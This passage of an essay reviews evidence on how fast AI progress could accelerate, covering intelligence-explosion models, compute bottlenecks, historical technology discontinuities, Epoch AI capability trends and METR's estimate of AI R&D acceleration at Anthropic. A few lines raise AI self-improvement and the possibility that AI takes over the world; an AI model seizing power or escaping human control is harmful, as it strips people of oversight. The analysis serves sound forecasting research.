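L is human labor, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating 90% of research tasks has the same effect as multiplying the workforce by ten. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, but never quite reaches 100%.

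In this model, software improves more slowly than exponentially, so there is no intelligence explosion. Research output still rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035, because automation, hiring and compute all add to it. Kwa concludes that under any reasonable model, superhuman AI researchers will arrive before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. This conclusion holds even if b is not positive, provided companies keep adding chips.

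### A parameter for suddenness

The essay *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020) puts gradual and sudden feedback into the same equation. It builds on a model from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which outside developers and the AI itself both work on improving the AI. In symbols, this is

dI/dt = cI + s × f(I) × I²

f(I) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d × (I − I_AGI)))

I is the system's intelligence, c is the effort of outside developers, and s is the strength of self-improvement. The function f is the share of its intelligence that the system can apply to improving itself. It rises from near 0 to near 1 as I passes the level I_AGI, and d sets how abrupt that rise is. Self-improvement switches on all at once if d is infinite, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined, and grows from modest beginnings if d is small, as Christiano expects.

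Growth accelerates earlier when d is smaller. In one comparison, the system reached AGI after 1.5 units of time with d = 0.5, and after more than 2 units in the sudden case. With the model's starting growth matched to the world economy's, one gradual run had doublings that took about nine years, four years and one year, which passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. The sudden run had two doublings of 23 years, followed by one of about a year.

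The level of intelligence doesn't jump even when d is infinite. With c = s = 1 and a threshold of 3, the growth rate quadruples as soon as the system crosses the threshold, and intelligence becomes infinite 0.29 time units later, well under half of the previous doubling time. A discontinuity measured in years of earlier progress would be zero on the day of the crossing and enormous soon afterward.

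The speed after the switch depends on the I² term, which amounts to b = 1. In Jones's equation, this would mean ideas never get harder to find. The essay is therefore more useful for showing the effect of a sudden switch than for estimating how long takeoff would last.

### More tasks or cheaper researchers

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that measuring AI technology with a single number misses an important distinction between capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computation produces on those tasks. With fixed numbers of chips and human researchers, progress accelerates indefinitely only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

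If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more of the automated work, and the people doing the rest become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computation. Tadepalli gives efficiency and capability each a rate of return that must exceed 1.

The return on efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labor. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research labor about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the return is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

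Tadepalli measures capability by time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how long typical research tasks take, each doubling automates around 60% of the work that only humans could do before. After subtracting the part due to bigger training runs, the return is 3.45.

Because both estimates are uncertain, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, only the return on capability did in 37%, only the return on efficiency in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli cautions that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the input ranges simply cover the published evidence. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws and is also harder to measure. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth did.

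How quickly progress accelerates depends on how far the return exceeds 1. In the simple equation, with λ = 1 and an initial growth rate of 0.92 a year, progress would take 15 years to become ten times faster with a return of 1.07, and about two years with a return of 1.89. A forecast of a fast takeoff therefore has to assume returns well above 1, or inputs that keep growing.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

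Tadepalli collects published estimates of the returns to software research, including these:

| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Davidson, conclude in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion. They base this on estimated returns of 1.2 to 1.9. If returns stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance at ten times today's pace within about 1.5 years. They acknowledge that the data are limited and the models stylized.

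The best objection is that as companies added researchers, they also gave them far more computation for experiments. An estimate that attributes all of the progress to researchers therefore overstates what more researchers could achieve with fixed chips. METR's equation can show how much this matters, although METR didn't intend it for the period after full automation. In the middle of METR's ranges, α + ζ is 0.9 and β is 0.65. Attributing all of the progress to labor gives a return of 0.9/0.65 = 1.4, which is inside the range that Chan and colleagues use. METR attributes only about a quarter of it to labor, which reduces the return to 0.33, and progress with fixed chips would then fade quickly. The return exceeds 1 only near the most favorable edge of METR's ranges.

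Chan and colleagues, however, offer a thought experiment that makes an explosion seem more plausible. If AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, they argue, progress would probably slow dramatically. With METR's middle values, it would slow by only 39%. If that figure seems too low, that is a reason to give labor more weight than METR does and to take an explosion more seriously.

### Would a shortage of chips stop it?

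The dispute over compute comes down to whether research labor can substitute for experiments. Economists often combine two inputs, here labor L and compute K, in the formula

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is positive, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is negative, they are complements, and fixed compute limits research output however much labor is added. Starting from equal amounts of both, unlimited labor would only double output if ρ is −1, but would raise it 87-fold if ρ is −0.155, the median value in the AI Futures Model. Compute is a bottleneck in both cases, but at −0.155 a very fast takeoff could happen before the bottleneck matters.

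Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether compute and labor are substitutes or complements in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They were substitutes in the baseline model but complements in a second version, which differed only in accounting for the growing size of leading models. The data don't show which version is right.

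The second version rests on a reasonable worry that researchers can learn what works in a large model only by testing it at nearly that size. If so, a useful experiment needs more computing power with every generation of models, and a million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend most of their time waiting for results. Historical evidence cited by Tadepalli supports this. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in the efficiency of training algorithms between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and the rest only about 2.6. If future improvements are similar, many of them would help little without larger training runs.

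Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and that more research could improve these predictions. AI researchers would also have a strong reason to look for such methods, since labor would be cheap and chips scarce. A related reply is that the feedback loop depends on the computation needed to run AI as well as to train it. In another study that Tadepalli cites, the computation needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for better hardware. That figure weakens the case for a bottleneck but doesn't refute it, because it comes from a small set of open models over a short period, when the supply of chips was also growing.

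Training time is a separate constraint. In the simple equation, every improvement speeds up research immediately, but Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. With b = 0.5, A goes from 100 to 10,000 in about four months, which leaves time for little more than one such run. Companies could instead keep improving a single model after its initial training, but nobody knows how much better it would get. Data may be less of a constraint for AI research than for fields such as biology, since AI agents can quickly test whether a change to a program works.

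Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. Over a ten-point rise, research would become 2.4 times as productive at 9% per point, compared with 4 times at 15%. They consider the estimate very rough, but find ample evidence that the effect has been growing.

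Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring companies to report such information to governments and outside auditors. In an equation like METR's, a company that spends efficiently divides its money in proportion to the exponents on labor and compute. The spending figures would therefore show how much research progress to attribute to labor, and whether the return is closer to 0.33 or 1.4.

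## How often have other technologies jumped?

Christiano and Yudkowsky each chose historical examples that suited their case. To estimate how often technologies jump, a forecaster also needs to count the cases where nothing unusual happened.

### What AI Impacts counted

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected around ninety suggestions of inventions that might have caused a jump, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora. It left many of them out because it found no relevant data, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The resulting *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

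The researchers measured each jump by the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it.

| Size of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 |
| A hundred years or more | 39 | 15 |
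| Ten years or more, and robust | 20 | 16 |
| A hundred years or more, and robust | 14 | 12 |

One event can cause jumps in several measures, so all 88 jumps came from 63 events, and the 14 in the last row came from only ten. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists those ten: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Grace had expected to find fewer.

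Twelve trends out of 38 is 32%, but AI Impacts looked mainly where it expected jumps, so it treats this as a loose upper bound for technology in general. The count also depends on which curve the researchers drew through the earlier points. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But British warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and if the researchers extend that hyperbolic trend instead, the jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years and the eleven smaller jumps in warship tonnage disappear.

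The jumps were concentrated in measures that few people were trying hard to improve. Of the 88 jumps, 73 came from 16 trends in some feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Six other trends tracked how well a product did its main job, and they had only two jumps, both smaller than a hundred years of progress. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that people search hard for improvements in measures they care about, and that there are usually plenty of small ones to find. The pattern supports Christiano's view, although six trends is a small sample.

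### Two jumps of more than a thousand years

Over roughly a thousand years, the power of explosives doubled twice, from about half that of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice that of TNT. The atomic bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, another eleven doublings, which would have taken more than 5,500 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and puts the jump at around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Other ways of drawing the trend still give over 3,000 years.

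However, AI Impacts found no sign that the atomic bomb brought a jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton around 1920. Building one more early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, and the average was $111,000 when the Manhattan Project's costs were spread over the nine bombs built by 1946. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the other parts of a conventional bomb.

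People who compare AI to nuclear weapons are often not thinking of the jump in explosive power. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that Yudkowsky's comparison is about a single nuclear pile, which quickly goes from almost inert to extremely reactive as physicists add material. The 7,000-year figure is not evidence about that kind of change.

The telegraph produced the other jump. Before 1858, a message from New York to London went by ship and took over a week. The first transatlantic cable sent 98 words in about 16 hours, and failed within weeks. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measured how fast a 140-character message could cross. It found a jump in 1858 equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate, and another of 1,335 years in 1866, when a better cable opened. The size of the 1858 jump depends on the length of the message,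 and Grace calculates that a ship would have beaten the first cable for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

Gradual progress can also cause a jump in one measure when it crosses a threshold on another. Aircraft became steadily faster after 1903, but their speed didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The plane that did so in 1919 averaged around four times the speed of the fastest liner. At 30 miles an hour, the Wright brothers' first aircraft would have been only about six years ahead of ships if it had had the range. Grace thinks that people who tracked rocket speeds could have predicted a similar jump from intercontinental missiles. So jumps aren't necessarily random events that come without warning.

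### Fifty technologies and a figure of 24%

AI Impacts searched for jumps, so its counts can't show what share of technologies have one. Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) instead draws 50 technologies from a list that Wikipedia's editors had compiled for other purposes. Sempere read about each one, usually just its Wikipedia entry, and judged whether its history contained a jump. The answer was yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. Sempere rated the jump as big for 12 of the 50 technologies (24%), including one of the maybes.

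Sempere brought this survey to the 2021 debate because people there kept mentioning a much lower figure, 5%. That figure came from a hypothetical question from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who asked what someone should believe if one technology in twenty had made a sudden leap in its impact. He then used 5% as a starting point for AI because he knew of nothing about AI that called for changing the estimate much.

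Shah accepted 24% as a reasonable chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history. His own figure was for a jump at the particular point where AI reaches roughly human level. He also had in mind a much larger jump than most of Sempere's, as if the first bomb that could destroy a city could also destroy the Earth. In addition, people had already worked on AI for sixty years and put a great deal of effort into it, which should have used up many of the easy discoveries. Shah said these points together would put his estimate well below 5% if he ignored the chance that his reasoning was wrong.

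Some of the 12 cases are also doubtful. For the transistor, Sempere's candidate for a jump was the MOSFET, the type that made integrated circuits possible. Shah replied that it was at first slower and less reliable than its predecessor, and that its advantages took decades of further work to achieve. Another participant pointed to data showing that computing power per dollar kept improving at practically the same rate when the MOSFET appeared in 1959.

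Printing is harder to classify. Shah was willing to count it as a discontinuity, and Sempere thought it absurd that AI Impacts had not found a large, robust one in the price of books. The price did fall sharply after the printing press, but Grace notes that it had apparently fallen about as far not long before, when paper replaced parchment. The press more clearly sped up growth in the number of books, which doubled every 104 years before it and every 43 years afterward, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*.

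An AI Impacts researcher commented on Sempere's survey that AI Impacts had already studied seven of the 12 technologies listed as having big jumps, and had confirmed three. If the same fraction held for all 12, about five of the 50 technologies, or 10%, would have a large and robust jump. Sempere had guessed that a third of the 12 would hold up under a closer look, which gives 8%. Counting all 12 gives 24%, and the gap between 8% and 24% comes mostly from how much evidence is required to call a jump real.

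### From a count to a yearly rate

For 11 of the 12 big jumps, Sempere gives the wait from the technology's start, or from 1750 if the technology is older. Printing is left out because its jump came in 1450. The waits range from 13 to 163 years and average 88, from which Sempere estimates about a 1% chance of a jump per year. That estimate applies only to technologies that eventually jump. A forecaster who doesn't know whether a technology will jump also has to count the years without a jump for the other 38 technologies.

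If those 38 have existed for 150 years each, again counting from 1750 at the earliest, adding the 969 years of waiting gives 6,669 years with 11 jumps, or a rate of 0.16% a year. With a prior that adds no data, the 95% range is 0.08% to 0.28%. Assuming 100 or 250 years instead of 150 would change the estimate to 0.23% or 0.11%, respectively. AI Impacts found a similar average, 0.1% a year per trend, for its large and robust jumps.

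At 0.16% a year, the chance of a big jump is 1.6% over a decade, about 5% over 30 years, and about 24% over 165 years. Shah's figure and Sempere's could therefore both be right for periods of different lengths.

A yearly rate can still mislead someone who cares about a particular level of capability. Imagine a trend that rises one unit a year for 86 years and gains 14 units in one further year. The jump takes up one year in 87, but a level chosen at random has a 14% chance of falling inside it, because the jump covers 14 of the 100 units. In Grace's data, large robust jumps supplied 14% of all progress in the average trend. If human-level AI is some level on a similar trend, a better starting estimate of the chance that a jump carries AI past it is 14%, rather than 1.6%. That is probably too high, since AI Impacts chose trends that were likely to have jumps. Even so, asking about one particular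 point doesn't lower the probability as much as Shah's first argument suggests.

### Are most innovations small?

The economist Robin Hanson expects the AI revolution to be gradual. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he argues that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances, in computer science as in other fields. One team is therefore unlikely to leap far ahead of all the others.

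The argument depends on how quickly innovations become rarer as their size increases. If sizes follow an exponential distribution, the largest 1% of innovations account for about 6% of total progress. Under a power law, they account for 10% if the exponent is 2 and 46% if it is 1.2. Hanson accepts that nuclear weapons and the origin of humans were exceptionally large steps, but sees no reason to expect AI to have more such steps than other fields.

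Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo Zero, which discarded all human knowledge of Go and still played better than earlier versions. Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how earthquake sizes are distributed, though two big gains in a row would be stronger evidence. His reply is fair if the forecaster already expects occasional very large advances. Someone who had assumed an exponential distribution should change their estimate more, because an advance ten times the average size is about a hundred times as likely under the heavy-tailed distribution used earlier for breakthroughs as under an exponential one.

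Hanson appeals to a large literature on innovation, but the post's own evidence is indirect. Citations to scientific papers have nearly the same spread in most fields once each paper's count is divided by its field's average. Hanson would expect citations to AI papers to be unusually uneven if AI advances were, but the post has no separate figures for AI. He concedes that citations might reflect only a paper's rank within its field, in which case the spread would look similar across fields however uneven the advances were, but he considers this unlikely.

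AI Impacts' data fit Hanson's view fairly well, since large robust jumps accounted for only 14% of progress in the average trend. But a commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that many small innovations can have a sudden combined effect, as when the atomic bomb's yield went from zero to 22 kilotons.

Hanson does expect sudden changes in the *rate* of innovation. *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022) identifies four so far: natural selection, human culture, farming and industry. Farming cut the economy's doubling time from about 250,000 years to 1,000, and industry cut it to 15. Hanson predicts from this pattern that another change will come within about 150 years, after which the economy would double every few weeks or months. Four events spread over the history of life are weak evidence for a date. However, Grace found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Fifteen of the 38 trends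 had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Faster progress may therefore follow a jump, although Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

### Do these rates apply to AI?

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, doubted in the 2021 debate that such histories have much bearing on AI. He imagined an alien telling someone in 1800 that new physics would one day allow bombs able to level cities. Bensinger argued that this person could learn almost nothing from the history of boat and building sizes about whether the first such bomb would also set fire to the atmosphere, because that depends on how the bomb works. He argued that the power of the first AGI likewise depends on how intelligence works. He also thought the relevant precedent was humans, who have already used general intelligence to take over the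 world.

Shah agreed that new physics would be a good reason to rely less on the base rate, but said that the base rate holds without such a reason. He gave the example of a claim that a stranger named Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. It is sensible to give this less than a 10% chance, despite knowing nothing about Alice. Learning that she loves Halloween should raise the probability a little, and learning that she runs a haunted house every year should raise it a lot. Shah had not yet heard similarly strong evidence for a jump in AI progress.

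A 5% base rate is odds of 1 to 19. If some feature of AI is four times as common among technologies that jump as among those that don't, it raises the chance of a jump to 17%. If it is twenty times as common, the chance rises to 51%. Bensinger in effect thinks that general intelligence is evidence at least as strong as this, in which case the base rate would matter little.

Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, was reluctant to grant this. If he gave a jump of this size more than a 5% chance because it depended on unknown facts about the physical world, he didn't see how to avoid giving more than 5% to countless start-ups that promise to revolutionize their industries. The investor Peter Thiel has backed many companies with grand plans for physical technology. As far as Karnofsky knew, none had come close to achieving those plans, though some had made money in less exciting ways. If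 plausible stories about why a field is special are about as common among failed ventures as among successful ones, such a story should barely change the odds. Karnofsky did not extend this doubt to the claim that AI might take over the world, for which he thought there were good reasons specific to AI.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the discussion, found Bensinger's point about physics fairly compelling but thought forecasters could still learn about people from history. If great leaps of insight are rare, a route to AGI that doesn't need one is more likely than a route that does. If people usually exaggerate how different a new technology is from older ones, they may be doing so with AI. Bensinger answered that neither fact would have helped anyone in 1800 estimate the power of a nuclear bomb.

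AI Impacts was not convinced by any argument it had seen that AGI is especially likely to bring a large jump, but it called the question open. One of its replies applies to Bensinger's case. If the first AGI had a new ability that transformed the economy, older measures, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would jump too, and large jumps in measures that people care about appear to be rare. This reply relies on that base rate, which Bensinger rejects.

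Bensinger granted that AGI might be mostly a bigger version of existing systems, or the last in a long series of systems that each slightly improved on the one before. He expected the evidence for that to come from computer science and the study of human thought, rather than from a list of past inventions that didn't take over the world. Shah said details about AI could radically change his 5% estimate.

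## Has AI progress itself been smooth or jumpy?

Shah's 5% was a starting point for someone with no special knowledge of AI. The next evidence to consider is AI's own record. It covers only a few years, but researchers have measured it far more closely than anyone measured progress in ships or explosives.

### A jump in level or a change in slope

A trend can break through a jump in level, a change in slope, or both. Write y for a measure of capability and t₀ for the date of the break:

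y(t) = a + bt + D(t) × (c + d(t − t₀))

Here D(t) is 0 before the break and 1 afterward. The jump, c, raises the line once, and the change in slope, d, makes it steeper from then on. AI Impacts counts only c as a discontinuity and measures its size as c/b years.

Suppose a score has been rising by 10 points a year. A one-time jump of 5 points puts it half a year ahead of its trend, and it is still 5 points ahead five years later. If the slope doubles instead, the score is 5 points ahead after six months and 50 points ahead after five years. A forecaster who sees only a single score six months after the change can't tell which of these happened, although they lead to very different dates for reaching a much higher score.

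Irregular releases make the problem worse. A developer's methods may improve every week, but outsiders notice only when a model comes out. If the underlying level rises by 14 points a year, a company that releases a model every three months gains 3.5 points each time. If it skips a release, the next gain is 7 points and looks like a leap. Frequent releases can mislead too, because periods with more data points get more weight in a fitted line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for this in some of its tests by drawing straight lines between successive record scores and using one value per day. Its main conclusions were the same with and without the correction.

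### Many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, or even months, before the best models score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this problem. They assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model scores 50% when C equals D. If α is 3, a model half a unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 82%, and one half a unit below scores 18%.

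Ho and colleagues fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they used WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to set both. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. They used no dates or training compute in the fit, so the nearly linear rise they found over time was not an assumption of the method.

They then looked for a change in slope. The best single break was in April 2024, when progress among leading models rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. To test this method, they ran the same search on artificial data. It usually found a true doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when nothing had changed. Even if the search never missed a real doubling, a reported acceleration would raise a forecaster's confidence that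 a doubling had occurred from 50% to only 72%.

The estimated break came five months before OpenAI's September release of o1-preview, the first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem step by step before answering. A sudden jump in September could have produced this early estimate if the two fitted lines have to meet at the break, because the second line must then start rising before the jump to reach the new level in time.

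Epoch AI's April 2026 study allowed for a sudden jump in scores as well as a change in the rate of improvement. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and judged each curve by how well it predicted the next six months of scores. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, separate lines for reasoning models and earlier models described the data best. Reasoning models started from a higher level than earlier models and then improved two to three times as fast.

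The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, too little to detect a break reliably. The three measures that did show acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so progress may have sped up less in other areas.

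### A straight line since September 2024?

Later figures from Epoch AI, using data up to September 1, 2026, separate the initial jump from the faster growth that followed. The trend line for older models rises by about 6 points a year, and the line for reasoning models by about 14. When o1-preview and o1-mini came out, the two lines were 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. That is far below the ten years that AI Impacts required to count a jump. By June 2026, the faster growth had added another 13.5 points, nearly three times the initial jump.

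Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all such arithmetic because AI capability has no scale on which every point represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. Calling a gain large or small therefore has no clear meaning. The objection is sound, but some comparisons need only the order of the scores. GPT-4.5 was the first non-reasoning model to beat o1-mini's score, and it came out five and a half months after o1-mini. Reasoning models therefore arrived with a lead of about half a year on any scale that ranks the models in the same order.

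Since then, the record has risen in very uneven steps but has stayed close to a straight line. The table shows six of the 13 record-setting reasoning models.

| Model | Released | Days since last record | Gain over last record | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 96 | 6.0 | +1.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 16 | 2.4 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 61 | 0.3 | −2.2 |
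| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 42 | 2.8 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 49 | 3.2 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 47 | 0.8 | +0.5 |

The largest gain was twenty times the smallest, but every record was within 2.2 points of the trend line, which is about eight weeks of progress.

A single line can fit the records well even if the slope changed partway through. A line fitted to the records up to GPT-5 Pro rises by 12.7 points a year, while one fitted from GPT-5 Pro onward rises by 18.3, about 1.45 times as fast. This is only weak evidence of a change, since the uncertainty around each score is several points wide.

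The newest scores strengthen it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. The straight line predicted about 168 for that month, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. The new record could be a one-time jump of 6 points, equal to five months of progress. It is also almost exactly what the line would have reached if its slope had doubled in June. By May 2027 the jump alone would put the record near 181, and the doubled slope would put it near 188. (Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new data come in, which can shift them by a point or more.)

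### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Public scores leave out models that companies use internally but have not released. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to some information about such models for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed around fifteen employees, and took no payment.

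METR found that Anthropic's scores on AECI, the company's version of the ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has about doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times.

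With models from all developers included, the ratio fell to 1.4, close to the tentative estimate of 1.45 from Epoch AI's public scores. The two figures aren't independent, because they rely on similar benchmarks and some of the same models. METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores less reliable.

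This acceleration could also be a single jump rather than a lasting change in pace. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, a lead of about five months, while the later but less capable Claude Opus 4.7 was only one point above the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be read this way, with one jump at Mythos, but argues that this reading fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Including more of these models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

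METR guesses that AI's help with research causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain and thinks other factors played a part in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

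In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates what the finding would imply for researchers' productivity. Progress comes from both training compute and better methods, and training compute is not growing any faster than before. If overall progress is now twice as fast, methods must therefore be improving two to three times as fast. If labor and experimental compute matter equally in finding better methods, research labor must have become four to nine times as productive, the square of the speedup in methods. Cotra's best guess is a factor of about ten, because faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

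The equal split matters a great deal. If labor instead accounts for only about a quarter of research progress, as in the METR model described earlier, it would have to be 16 to 81 times as productive to have the same effect. Either labor matters more than it does in that model, or AI's help explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

A change in slope is also hard to date as it happens. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in mid-July, months before METR published its estimate.

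### Time horizons and the predicted plateau

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR researcher David Rein, explains METR's figure of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 at a 50% success rate. METR originally found that the time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year, with signs that the doubling time had fallen to four months in 2024. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

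That essay describes a different pattern for time horizons measured at an 80% success rate. They seem to have stagnated after GPT-4, risen rapidly as companies scaled up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and returned to their earlier slope after o3. If so, part of the apparent change in slope was a jump in level spread over many months.

Longer time horizons are also harder to measure. The original 170 tasks include small software chores and research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours. If the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 grew tenfold in a year, it would reach 48 hours, much longer than those problems take. In METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure.

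Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the same data could point to a plateau. A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, looks exponential at first, is steepest at an inflection point halfway up and then levels off. They fitted a sigmoid to the data for 15 leading models released up to November 2025, and its inflection point fell in June 2025.

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so this curve would level off at twice its June 2025 height. Ho and colleagues' formula for converting capability into a time horizon gives about 1.8 hours for o3, a leading model at the time, which suggests a ceiling of under four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the fitted data, had already passed that ceiling.

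Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which treats a time horizon as the product of two components:

time horizon = γ₁ × b(t) × (1 + γ₂ × r(t))

Here b is the quality of the underlying language model and r is the quality of its reasoning. Each follows its own sigmoid from 0 to 1, while γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. When one component flattens, the other can keep the product growing, so a series of separate technologies can look like a single exponential trend. The estimated inflection points are November 2024 for b and June 2026 for r. The model's projection stays close to METR's exponential trend until early July 2026 and then levels off, unless a breakthrough comparable to reasoning adds a third component.

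In the model, both components are at least halfway to their ceilings by June 2026, so each can at most double again, and time horizons can grow less than fourfold after that date. Enough time has passed to check this roughly. Between June and November 2026, the best ECI score rose from 162.5 to 174, or about 0.48 units on Ho and colleagues' original scale. By their formula, that gain corresponds to a time horizon six times as long. If three of the points came from revisions to the index, the increase would still be 3.7-fold, close to the model's limit for all growth after June 2026.

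The formula comes from models released before 2026, so the exact multiple is doubtful. Still, the plateau did not begin when the model predicted. Its defenders could reply, perhaps correctly, that AI's help with research was the next breakthrough. But if they can add a component whenever growth continues, the model cannot be used to date a plateau until someone estimates how often breakthroughs come. Ge and colleagues leave that estimate to others and say they aim to offer a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast. They also warn that their error figures are not directly comparable with METR's.

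### Workplace tasks: crashing waves or a rising tide?

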